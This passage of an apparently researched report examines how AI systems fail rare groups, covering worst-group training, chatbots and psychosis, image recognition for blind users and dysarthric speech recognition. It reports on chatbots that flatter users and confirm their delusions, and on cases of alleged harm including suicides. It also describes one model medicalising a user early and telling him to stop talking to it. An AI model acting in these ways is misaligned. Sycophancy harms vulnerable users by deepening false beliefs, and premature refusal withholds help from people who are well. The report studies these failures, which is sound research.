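Group DRO greatly improved the worst group's accuracy, but average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points. Reweighting did almost as well on the pictures but slightly lowered the worst group's accuracy on the sentences. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that reweighting overemphasised the rarest group of sentences at the expense of the others.

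The model can still easily overfit small groups, memorising their examples without learning a rule that carries over to new ones. One group DRO model trained on the bird pictures was 15.4 points less accurate on new pictures than on training pictures for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point less accurate for the largest. Adding a correction that gives extra priority to smaller groups raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The smallest groups in these experiments made up 0.7% to 1.2% of the training data, at least ten times the 0.07% in OpenAI's estimate. The method may work less well at 0.07%, especially if the group supplies only a few dozen examples.

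Group DRO also requires a group label for every training example, though it doesn't need labels once the model is in use. Such labels seldom exist for web text, and collecting them for psychosis would mean recording diagnoses. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid labels by giving more weight to any example with a high loss, so the developer only has to guess the size of the smallest group to protect. In their typing experiment, this raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to continue from 70% to 85%, with a slight drop for Standard American English.

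The guarantee behind this method weakens quickly for very small groups. To cover a group with share α, training must allow for every data distribution within a distance of (1/α − 1)² from the real one. That distance is 16 for a group of 20%, but about two million for a group of 0.07%. A handful of examples with the highest loss can then dominate training, even if they don't come from the rare group. Some may be spam or typing errors, and Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an attacker could create high-loss examples that look like a minority group. High loss is also an unreliable sign of harm, since a reply that agrees with a delusion may be easy to predict and so have a low loss.

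Protecting the worst-served group regardless of the effect on everyone else can also be a mistake. If the developer in the cartel example must pick a single answer, this rule selects B however rare deluded senders are, because the worst result under B is 0.6 and under A it is −10. If one sender in a million is deluded, B improves that sender's result by 11 but lowers everyone else's by 0.4 each, or about 400,000 in total. Hashimoto and colleagues link their approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off as well off as possible, and acknowledge that critics of Rawls have called this extremely averse to risk.

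### Worst-group methods for preference data

The method that gives *MaxMin-RLHF* its name applies the same idea to ratings. It sorts raters into clusters by how well different reward models predict their choices, and retrains one reward model on each cluster until the assignments settle. It then trains the chatbot to achieve

max over π of min over *i* of *F*ᵢ(π),

where π is the chatbot's behaviour and *F*ᵢ is its average reward according to cluster *i*, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. At each step, the chatbot learns from the reward model of whichever cluster it currently serves worst.

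In three tests, Chakraborty and colleagues compared the chatbot's answers with those of the model they had started from. MaxMin-RLHF won between 54.5% and 60% of comparisons for each group. Ordinary training with ten times as many raters from one group as from the other won only about 45% for the smaller group. When ordinary training also had equal numbers from both groups, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage shrank to between 1 and 8 percentage points. The clustering eventually placed every simulated rater correctly, but it too started from two equally large groups. A cluster containing 0.07% of raters would be much harder to find, particularly if each person rated only a few replies.

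Other researchers have changed how training handles the groups. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group goal directly to pairs of replies, without a reward model. They add the group's name or description to the prompt, so the chatbot can answer the same question differently for different groups. They acknowledge that the worst-group goal may be too conservative and lower average performance. *APPA* (2026) criticises MaxMin-RLHF for discarding every group but the worst at each step, and gives all groups some weight throughout. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps the weights unchanged and compares each reply's reward with those typical of its own preference group, so that the majority's rewards don't set the standard for everyone.

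Some of the supporting evidence is weak. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) found that separate reward models cut the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The data came from 60 simulated raters who differed mainly in how long and how technical they liked answers to be. The paper calls one group a majority and the other two minorities, but each had 20 raters, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of rarity.

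Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that reducing the highest group loss can leave other groups far from their best possible result. For example, if one group's questions are so hard that its loss cannot fall below 2, worst-group training does not reward lowering a second group's loss from 1.5 to 0.5. Their newer method instead compares each group's result with what the best single policy for that group would achieve, and they prove a guarantee that covers all the named groups at once, even when they overlap.

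The method was tested on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by traits such as age and expertise. For the worst-served group, distortion was 1.08, where 1 matches the best single policy for that group and higher is worse. A method that learned one policy for everyone from the population's overall taste scored 1.28, worse than serving the four coffees at random, which scored 1.12.

The guarantee has two conditions that are hard to meet for severe illness. The software must have a label for each user's group, both in training and when people use the chatbot. The training data must also include enough comparisons from each group to keep the error small, and a million comparisons from a million randomly chosen users would include only about 700 from a group that makes up 0.07% of users. A developer could deliberately recruit more people from that group, but only if it knew whom to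 recruit.

All these methods also measure how well a chatbot serves a group by its members' ratings. Giving more weight to deluded raters who prefer agreement would therefore train the chatbot to confirm delusions more often.

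## Why can an answer that suits most people harm someone with psychosis?

A reply can please a person with delusions and still worsen their condition, so their ratings are a poor guide to which answers are good. Garcia and colleagues try to explain why chatbots produce such replies through what they call the problem of atypicality, which rests on a difference between what is typical of a model and what is typical of a reader.

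If someone asks for the last king of France before the First Republic, for example, a model might assign 99% probability to "Louis XVI", making that the model-typical response. An interpretation is typical of a population if most of its members would understand the words and their implications that way. Most people would read "Do everyone a favour, please" as a mild request, but someone prone to paranoia might read it as a threat or a veiled instruction to kill themselves.

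The argument then runs as follows.

1. A model learns from text that mostly reflects typical interpretations.
2. It therefore treats a message as if a typical person had sent it, and favours the reply that would suit that person.
3. Most users do write and read in the typical way, so for them the model-typical reply is usually appropriate.
4. Atypical interpretations are more common among psychiatric patients, for example in psychosis, intellectual disability or acute intoxication.
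5. For these patients, the model-typical reply may be inappropriate even when the model works exactly as its developers intended.

The case report *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who found coded messages about a "mission" in ordinary online media. He avoided drinking water for fear of dissolving the messages. During treatment, he began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. Someone who interprets media this way could find a hidden instruction in almost any reply.

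### What practical advice does to a delusion

Unlike this patient, the man who wrongly believes that a cartel is after him uses words much as anyone would, and he means that criminals want to hurt him. But his belief is false, and he can take advice to hide or call the police as outside confirmation that the danger is real. A man who has crossed a drug gang already knows he is in danger, so the same advice only tells him what to do about it. If the deluded man hides and nobody comes, he may conclude that hiding saved him, and he has meanwhile cut himself off from people who might have helped him doubt the belief.

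Garcia and colleagues count this as collusion, which can make a delusion last longer. A lasting delusion can damage the man's relationships, keep him from treatment and endanger him or others. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s to whom something similar may have happened. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, although a single case cannot show how ill he would have become without the chatbot.

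Some safety tests now treat such advice as a failure. Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026) use a language model to judge whether a reply to someone with psychosis encourages a delusion, adds to it or gives advice in line with it. Telling the man to hide would fail. But the judge's instructions state that the user shows signs of psychosis, information that the chatbot in the cartel example does not have.

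### Why accuracy is not enough

Garcia and colleagues argue against trying to solve this problem by making chatbots say only true things. They first object that language models inevitably produce some falsehoods. This is their weakest point, since a standard can be right even if no model always meets it. They also argue that a chatbot often cannot find out what is true. For example, it cannot tell from the words "The cartel is after me" whether a cartel is after the man.

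Garcia and colleagues mainly object that a reply can do harm without being false. Questions, requests and expressions of affection are neither true nor false. The researchers cite a Florida boy with anxiety and mood disorders who took his own life after a chatbot, playing a fictional character, urged him to come home to her. The same words might have been harmless in a role-play with someone else. Garcia and colleagues therefore propose judging replies by their appropriateness, meaning whether they meet the needs of the person and the setting.

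True statements can strengthen a false belief if someone selects them to please the listener. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user. She starts undecided between a true view and a false one. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot answers with one of two facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of favouring the true view and a 40% chance of favouring the false one.

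If she assumes the chatbot picks its facts at random, she should multiply the odds of the false view by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for each fact that supports it and divide them by 1.5 for each fact against it. She becomes 99% sure of the false view once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it. This rarely happens with an impartial chatbot, which mentions a fact for the false view only 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot picks whichever fact agrees with what she has just said. When she has voiced the false view, there is a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports it. True facts then tend to make her surer of the false view, and the surer she becomes, the more often she voices it. Limiting the chatbot to true facts made these spirals less common in the simulations but did not eliminate them.

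### Four ways to answer a delusion

Suppose a patient with paranoid schizophrenia writes that aliens speak directly into his brain and have chosen him for a mission. Even if the software correctly identifies this as a delusion, it still needs a way to respond. Garcia and colleagues describe four approaches a clinician could take. The sample replies here are invented and apply these approaches to the man who fears the cartel.

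| Approach | What the clinician does | When it is suitable | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic validation | Acknowledges the feelings without endorsing the belief | Trust is fragile, treatment has just begun, or the patient is in acute distress | "That sounds terrifying." |
| Reality testing | Gently questions the belief | The patient trusts the clinician, or wants help in telling delusion from reality | "Could the car outside belong to a neighbour?" |
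| Redirection | Moves the conversation to something else | The delusion matters little to the treatment, or discussing it would do harm | "How have you been sleeping?" |
| Collusion | Plays along with the belief | Generally harmful | "Stay away from the windows." |

The first three replies are all compatible with the truth, so the choice between them depends on the patient's state at that moment, his relationship with the clinician and the plan for his treatment.

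Psychiatrists combine these approaches. For *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, Zangrilli and colleagues recorded five psychiatrists in first meetings with 14 patients and found 296 passages in which a psychiatrist addressed a delusion. In 127, the psychiatrist asked what the patient believed, which none of the four labels quite covers. In another 117, the psychiatrist challenged the belief or explored other explanations. Only 24 were about the patient's emotions. The clinical review *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* notes that patients in this study often became defensive when psychiatrists questioned their logic.

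Clinicians also disagree about what good communication is. *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation* reports that many psychiatrists learned in training not to respond to delusional beliefs, and that many clinicians still fear that an empathic discussion will make the beliefs worse. So a developer who wants a chatbot to respond like an expert must first decide which experts to follow.

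Chatbots can easily go from validating a person's emotions to supporting their delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) simulated conversations with distressed users, some deluded and some not. When open models validated a deluded user's emotions, 73% to 81% of those replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. In matching conversations without a delusion, the range was 28% to 38%.

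### The Adam Raine case

In *LLMs and mental health*, Garcia, Chua and Brah apply their argument to Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had helped him plan his death. Garcia and colleagues argue that the harmful replies were model-typical. In their view, a model trained on the general population's language answered him as it would have answered a typical person who wrote the same words, and the answer might have been acceptable for that person.

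The case only partly fits the argument. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT at first responded with crisis resources, so the conversation already contained signs of danger. The failure was giving those signs too little weight, not lacking them. Garcia and colleagues also do not claim that Raine misread the replies. Their argument has shifted from users who interpret words unusually to users with an unusual purpose, so it now applies to many more people but is less informative about psychosis.

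### How far context solves the problem

A model does not necessarily treat every message as if a typical person had sent it. Its reply depends on the whole conversation, so its typical answer to a message that expresses a delusion can differ from its typical answer to the public. A model can learn from clinical texts and expert-written examples that certain statements call for a different kind of reply.

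A few weak clues can together be strong evidence that a user is deluded. Each clue multiplies the odds of delusion by how many times as likely a deluded person is to give it as anyone else. Suppose that 6.5% of people who send the cartel message are deluded, as in an earlier example, and that the man then adds that his neighbours are signalling to the gang with their porch lights. If deluded senders are 50 times as likely as the others to add this, the probability that he is deluded rises to about 78%. These figures are invented. A model that has learned to predict good replies should behave roughly as if it had done this calculation, even if it never does so explicitly.

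Some newer models respond well to delusional content. Aquilina and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% to 61% for four open models. All six generate text from learned probabilities, so generating text this way cannot by itself explain the failures. However, the study covered emotional dependence on an AI, belief in a sentient AI and spiritual missions, and left out delusions of persecution. A delusion is easier to recognise from the words alone when a user calls the chatbot a god than when he says he fears a drug gang.

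Conversation history can also make a model's replies riskier. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* tested five models with the same conversation, in which a researcher played a man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Human raters scored the risk in each reply from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average was 0.77 when it received only a test message, and 2.12 when that message followed all 116 turns of the conversation. GPT-5.2 Instant's average fell from 0.33 with no history to 0.04 after 50 turns, and the model cited the man's earlier statements as reasons for concern.

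By the end of that conversation, GPT-4o had adapted to this particular user, which made it likely to tell him that the world is a simulation. Few people would expect a chatbot to say this to a stranger, so atypicality does not easily explain its replies. Treating him more like an average person would have been safer.

Real chat logs suggest that newer models still have this problem. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. GPT-4o gave delusional replies, such as endorsing a false belief, 50.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 15.6% of the time. This rate rose by about 4 percentage points when the input included 100 more earlier messages, even after adjusting for similar behaviour in the chatbot's earlier replies. The researchers deliberately selected harmful conversations,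 so these rates do not apply to ordinary use.

Delusions of persecution can also go unchallenged when there are plenty of clues. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, describes a pattern in which the chatbot confirmed claims of stalking and surveillance over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Some users asked whether they were crazy. More information about these users would probably not have helped, because the model was already misusing the information it had.

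### Users with no psychiatric history

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, according to Chandra and colleagues, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. If ordinary users can develop such beliefs, the harm cannot come only from users who interpret answers in unusual ways. Chandra and colleagues' simulations support this in theory, since a rational user can also develop false beliefs when her only mistake is to trust the chatbot to be impartial.

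*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) goes further and suggests that changing one's beliefs, or even falling in love with a chatbot, may be an appropriate response to a system that companies designed to win trust. It warns against treating all such experiences as illness. But someone with no psychiatric history may still have been ill. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, found that an unusually large share of AI psychosis cases were first episodes, and many people in a first episode would have had no earlier diagnosis of psychosis. Torres's ketamine use also makes his case hard to classify.

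### What remains of the argument

Atypicality explains a harmful answer most convincingly when nothing in the text suggests that the user has psychosis. Without earlier conversation for context, GPT-5.2 often treated delusional statements as philosophy or metaphor, which is how a typical person might have meant them. Someone who is becoming ill may also start with questions that anyone could ask.

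For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues wrote a script of 30 daily messages from a man whose delusions escalate, and sent it to 15 models. On the first day he is tired and stressed, and asks whether companies or governments might be tracking his data. By the third day he has slept badly and keeps thinking that someone is watching him through his devices. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already treating the conversation as a clinical problem by then, and advised him to stop talking to it. GPT-5.1 Thinking did not treat it as clinical until day 14, and four models never did.

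Sterna and colleagues call Haiku's response premature medicalisation, because it left little room to explain or explore what the user was experiencing. Many healthy people worry about surveillance and sleep badly, so a chatbot that reacts this early will sometimes treat a well person as ill. The study did not measure how often this happens, because it had no matching script for a healthy user.

The argument also holds when the right response depends on facts outside the text. A chatbot can ask about these facts, but the deluded man may sincerely reply that he has seen the gang's car. Garcia and colleagues point out that some patients do not realise they are ill, and that people in an acute crisis may be unable to describe their state. The 19-year-old who found coded messages was guarded even with his doctors. Garcia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reduce the problem but not remove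 it, and that developers should release psychiatric chatbots in stages.

Missing facts do the most harm when no single reply suits everyone who might have sent the message. The cautious reply described earlier is a tolerable compromise for the cartel message, because it is only a little less direct than the best reply to a man in real danger. A compromise is harder to find when two patients with delusions write the same words, but one wants help testing the belief and the other would break off contact if anyone questioned it.

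## Where data and performance have both been measured, does scarcity explain failure?

Outsiders cannot measure how much of a chatbot's training data comes from people with psychosis, so it is hard to test whether scarcity causes bad replies to them. Image and speech recognition allow a better test because researchers have counted the relevant data for some systems, and people can check whether a label or transcript is correct.

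### Photographs by blind and low-vision people

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns from pictures paired with captions. It converts a picture into one list of numbers and a text into another, and training makes the two lists similar when the picture and text belong together. To name the object in a new photograph, it picks the label whose numbers are closest to the picture's.

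*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on two collections of images taken by blind and low-vision people. ORBIT contains videos of 486 objects filmed by 67 people, and VizWiz-Classification contains 8,900 photographs from users of a phone app. On average, the models were 15 percentage points less accurate on these collections than on ordinary web pictures. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst.

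Some objects in ORBIT, such as guide canes and Braille displays, assist blind people in particular. CLIP recognised these "disability objects" less often than everyday objects such as keys.

| Accuracy | Filmed alone | In clutter | Filmed alone, after five example pictures | In clutter, after five example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% | 86.2% | 54.5% |
| Other objects | 58.9% | 50.9% | 88.3% | 69.1% |
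| Gap in points | 17.1 | 25.1 | 2.1 | 14.6 |

The paper's text gives a gap of 21.1 points for objects filmed alone, but the gap calculated from its table is 17.1. The text seems to have used the average of the gaps in the two settings, 17.1 and 25.1.

To see whether scarcity was responsible, Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of three large training collections and found that disability objects appeared 16 to 17 times less often than other objects. That ratio depends heavily on the method of counting. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, they found 18,326 mentions of disability objects and 425,046 of other objects, and divided each total by the number of search terms. But they used about 15 search terms for each kind of disability object and only two for each other kind, and obscure terms lower the average. Their totals of 222 and 312 search terms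 imply about 15 kinds of disability object and 156 other kinds. That gives about 1,200 mentions per kind of disability object and 2,700 per other kind, a ratio of just over two. This probably understates the difference, because two search terms will miss many mentions of a common object. Disability objects are rarer by either method, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Larger training collections made CLIP more accurate on both kinds of object but left the gap between them roughly constant. A simple rule would explain this. Suppose that accuracy on an object grows with the logarithm of *n*, the number of training pictures that show it:

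accuracy = *a* + *b* log *n*.

The gap between a common object and a rare one is then *b* log(*n*₁/*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of pictures of each. Collecting ten times as much web data multiplies both numbers by ten, which leaves their ratio and the gap unchanged. The caption counts fit this pattern. LAION-2B has seven times as many noun phrases as LAION-400M, but disability objects are about equally rare in both. To close the gap, developers would have to raise the share of rare objects, for example by collecting pages from makers of assistive devices.

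Other evidence links frequency to accuracy. CLIP was 7.1 points less accurate when a label described an object's material ("plastic cup") than when it described the colour ("yellow mug"), and captions mention colours about four times as often as materials. But colour may just be easier to see in a photograph. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes vision models' failures to how rarely an object appears in the training data, rather than to the prompt or the training objective.

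Five example pictures of each object nearly closed the gap for objects filmed alone. The researchers averaged the numbers CLIP produced for the five pictures and matched each new photograph to the object with the nearest average. Because this method doesn't change CLIP or use the text labels, the result suggests that CLIP could already distinguish a guide cane from other objects visually, and mostly lacked the connection between the object and its name. Replacing the bare label with a description written by GPT-4 also reduced the gap for objects filmed alone, to as little as 6.9 points. In cluttered scenes, though, even 40 example pictures left disability objects 14 to 15 points behind. The examples also worked far better when CLIP had first been trained on a very large general collection.

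Such failures can spread to systems built on CLIP. DALL-E 2, an image generator that used CLIP in training, drew the right object in 74 of 80 pictures when asked for everyday objects, but in only 18 of 80 when asked for disability objects. When asked for a "guide cane", it drew objects such as a walking stick.

### Rare objects or poor photographs?

Blind photographers often cannot check whether a picture is sharp, well lit or properly framed. Massiceti and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each flaw with the others held constant. In ORBIT, poor lighting lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, blur by 11, and unusual angles and partly hidden objects by 9 each. Even after adjusting for these flaws, accuracy was 29 points lower for objects that only blind people use than for other objects. Most flaws lowered accuracy no more for these objects than for others, so photo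 quality and unfamiliar objects look like largely separate causes. VizWiz-Classification has no disability objects among its 200 categories, so the rarity of such objects cannot explain errors there.

A model may fail on poor-quality photos because its training data contains few of them, since people seldom post blurred or sideways pictures on the web. Alternatively, the photos may lack the information the model needs.

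Garg and colleagues' test helps separate these explanations. They collected 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people, all of which sighted annotators could identify, and asked four models to name the product, brand and variety. GPT-4.1 was right for 98.5% of good photographs and 74.9% of flawed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 95.7% to 71.7%. Two open models started at about 86% and fell further, Llama 3.2 90B to 44.1% and Molmo 72B to 36.1%.

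Rotation is a useful case because a sideways photograph contains the same information as an upright one. When rotation was the only flaw, GPT-4.1 identified 89.1% of products and Molmo only 34.5%. This group had only 55 photographs, and they showed different products from the good ones, but lost information can hardly explain a drop as large as Molmo's. Models also failed on badly framed pictures of Tide detergent and Sprite Zero. These brands almost certainly appear often in web data, and only this kind of picture of them is rare. Garg and colleagues suspect that models learn from sharp pictures and never learn to handle blur, but they did not test this by training a model on blurred ones.

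Descriptions have become much better in everyday use. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used an app with GPT-4o for two weeks. The app's descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 for an older captioning model in the team's previous study. The app had more trouble with follow-up questions, answering 22.2% wrongly and declining to answer another 10.8%. Some errors were dangerous and hard to notice, such as a wrong dose of medicine. The study had no sighted comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of these errors sighted users would also have encountered. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now old, and current models may do better.

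### What happened when researchers collected impaired speech

Speech recognition provides stronger evidence, because researchers have supplied the missing data and measured the effect. The main measure is word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser gets wrong, adds or omits, divided by the number of words spoken. Character error rate is the same calculation with letters.

Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used in speech. It can result from Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerves that control movement. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest public English collection of dysarthric speech suitable for repeatable tests before 2024 held 22 hours from 16 people. The Speech Accessibility Project,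 led from the University of Illinois, has since recorded far more, and its 2025 competition used about 415 hours from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke.

Teams could train on 290 hours of these recordings. The organisers tested the systems on different speakers and left out any sentence that appeared in the training data. The baseline was Whisper-large-v2, an OpenAI model trained on 680,000 hours of general audio, so the 290 hours equalled about 0.04% of what it had already been trained on. Its word error rate on the final test was 17.82%, and the winning team's was 8.11%. The winner started from a different public model, Parakeet, which may account for some of the difference. But the third-placed team fine-tuned the same Whisper model as the baseline and reached 10.51%.

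This is good evidence that the original model lacked suitable data. Even with such data, ten of the 22 teams failed to beat the baseline's word error rate. A newer general model was no substitute for the data either, since Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 22.81% without fine-tuning, worse than its predecessor's.

In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a newer kind of model that takes both sound and written instructions. Fine-tuning one such model, Voxtral-Small, on the project's recordings cut its word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% for speakers who were not in its training data.

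The project has since launched a second competition, one of 16 that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted for its 2026 programme (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026). In the rules, the project makes character error rate the main measure and promises a larger collection with a better balance of conditions. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes one entry, which used about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. On the first hidden test, its character error rate was 7.81%, compared with 15.26% for the official baseline, and its word error rate was 11.69%, compared with 21.53%. Results from the second hidden test were not out when the paper was written in November 2026. The new test has a different mix of speakers, so these figures do not mean that recognition has become worse since 2025. Only 13 of the 193 people in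 the two hidden test sets have Parkinson's disease, which dominated the first competition.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared Parakeet before and after fine-tuning on 41 new speakers from outside the hidden tests.

| Condition | Speakers | Character error before | Character error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 7.51% | 4.76% |
| ALS | 10 | 8.60% | 4.95% |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 20.37% | 8.49% |
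| Down syndrome | 7 | 14.73% | 7.00% |
| Stroke | 4 | 20.59% | 8.56% |

These figures are rough because each condition had so few speakers. In a larger analysis of 124 new speakers, Nguyen and colleagues grouped people by how badly a different recogniser had transcribed their speech, and scored only sentences that were not in the training data. Fine-tuning removed 20% of the errors for the best-transcribed group and 41% for the worst-transcribed group, but that group's character error rate was still 30.6%, down from 51.9%.

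Part of the apparent benefit of fine-tuning can come from learning the test sentences. For new speakers, fine-tuning removed 84% of the errors on sentences that other people had read in the training data, but only 35% on new sentences. A test that reuses sentences from the training data could therefore make data scarcity look much easier to fix than it is.

### Rarity inside the rare group

Data collected from a rare group can still represent some of its members poorly. *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts for Dysarthric Speech* (Wagner, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the make-up of one release of the project's data. About 74% came from people with Parkinson's disease, 14% from people with ALS, 6% from people with cerebral palsy, 4% from people with Down syndrome and 2%, less than seven hours of speech, from people who had had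 a stroke. The imbalance arose largely because the project recruited only people with Parkinson's disease for most of 2023.

Severe impairment is rare in the data as well. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) reports that, in the first competition's data, speech therapists' ratings of intelligibility cluster at the mildest of seven levels. Fine-tuning that reduces only the average error can therefore neglect the most severe cases in the group.

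One of Wagner and colleagues' fine-tuned models had a word error rate of 8.05% overall but 22.95% for people with Down syndrome. When the researchers added artificial dysarthric speech to the training data, the overall rate fell to 7.47%, but the rate for people with Down syndrome was still 22.10%.

Error rates do not closely follow each condition's share of the data. In the 2025 competition, the five best systems averaged a word error rate of 10.06% for Parkinson's disease and 7.36% for ALS, although ALS supplied far less speech. The baseline had scored about 17% for both. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ALS speakers in the test may have varied less from one another. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, error rates for cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke were also higher before any fine-tuning, so some of that speech may be harder to recognise regardless of how much of it a model is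 trained on.

Severity seems to affect recognition accuracy more than diagnosis does. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight commercial services on TORGO, a small speech collection that includes eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS. The leading services had word error rates of about 1% to 2% for the two mildly affected speakers, but every service exceeded 51% for the four severely affected speakers. People with mild dysarthria sound enough like the typical speakers in the training data to benefit from it, while people with severe dysarthria have few close matches there, and perhaps few even in a collection of impaired speech. The number of people who share a diagnosis can therefore be a poor guide to how much useful data a model has for any one of them.

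### Other people's speech or one's own

If impaired speakers differ so much, recordings of a system's user may help more than recordings of other people. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (Raja, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using a small version of Whisper and the eight impaired speakers in TORGO. The average word error rate was 70.9% without extra training, 49.3% after training on other impaired speakers, and 36.5% after training only on the user's own recordings, even though TORGO held only about 16 minutes of usable speech per person.

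Combining the user's own recordings with other people's speech gave 32.6%, but this figure takes the best of several models for each user. The average across those models was 36.5%, no better than using the user's recordings alone. Other people's speech helped more when the user had recorded little. When a model was trained on other people's speech first, 128 of the user's recordings worked about as well as 256 without that step.

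Training on other impaired speakers can also make recognition less accurate. For the man with the clearest speech, Whisper's word error rate rose from 7.1% to 9.8% after it was trained on the others. His speech was closer to that of the typical speakers for whom Whisper already worked than to that of the group researchers had placed him in.

A user's own recordings may help less when there is much more training data. In Nguyen and colleagues' study of more than a thousand speakers, the character error rate on new sentences was 5.02% for people in the training data and 6.42% for people outside it. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a new user is probably more likely to resemble someone in a large and varied collection.

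Training on a person's own recordings can make a useless speech recogniser useful for someone with a very unusual voice. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) studied one German speaker whose dysarthria came from a viral brain disease. Whisper's word error rate for this person was 128.4%. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can add words that nobody said. Fine-tuning on 1.4 hours of the speaker's recordings reduced it to 15.8%. With 22.5 hours it fell to 10.7%, and with nearly 100 hours to 9.7%.

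The sound must therefore have contained most of the information needed to identify the words, although people also had to concentrate hard to understand the speaker. The original model lacked training on this voice. To provide it, however, the speaker read aloud for 92 hours in total, at home and with long breaks, and said that recording any other way would have been impossible. The test above also used fairy tales, like most of the training data. On sentences from everyday use, the word error rate was 38.0% after the first 1.4 hours and fell to 7.8% only with all the read recordings. Huber and colleagues doubt that the model would work for other people without recordings of their own speech.

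### What carries over to chatbots

These results make it plausible that a small, well-chosen set of examples could improve how a chatbot responds to severely ill people, even if adding more data of a general kind would not. They also suggest that data collected from people with psychosis could still leave out those whose illness is most severe or least typical.

It is less clear whether telling a chatbot an ill user's diagnosis would help it serve them better. Moure and colleagues gave ten models the speaker's diagnosis, and in some tests also a clinician's ratings of the speech. This made little difference or increased the errors. In the two models they examined more closely, unrelated text of the same length raised the errors almost as much, which suggests that the extra text, rather than the medical details, caused the increase. These results may not apply to chatbots, because a diagnosis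 gives little help in identifying a spoken word but could completely change the best reply to a man who says that a cartel is after him.

A label can also prompt stereotypes. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) asked 15 models to describe pictures of people, then asked again about the same pictures while mentioning that the person might have a disability. The second descriptions often contained inferences that the pictures didn't support. The rate ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o, which often declined to give a full description, to 94.3% for Gemma-3-4B. In one example, a model described a person working at a tidy desk as "withdrawn and tense" when the prompt mentioned a mental health disorder.

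The largest difference is that transcription usually has one right answer, with small exceptions. For the question "how do you spell exercise", the transcript "how do you feel exercise" has fewer wrong words than "how to spell exercise", but the second is closer in meaning. Even then, the speaker knows what he meant and can correct the text. Huber and colleagues' app relied on the speaker to fix errors during everyday use, and these corrections supplied 8.8 hours of further data.

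Nobody can correct a chatbot's reply to a delusion in the same way, because deluded users may prefer agreement and clinicians disagree about what a good reply is. So the benefit of more examples would depend on who wrote them as well as how many there were.

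## How do chatbots respond to severely ill users?

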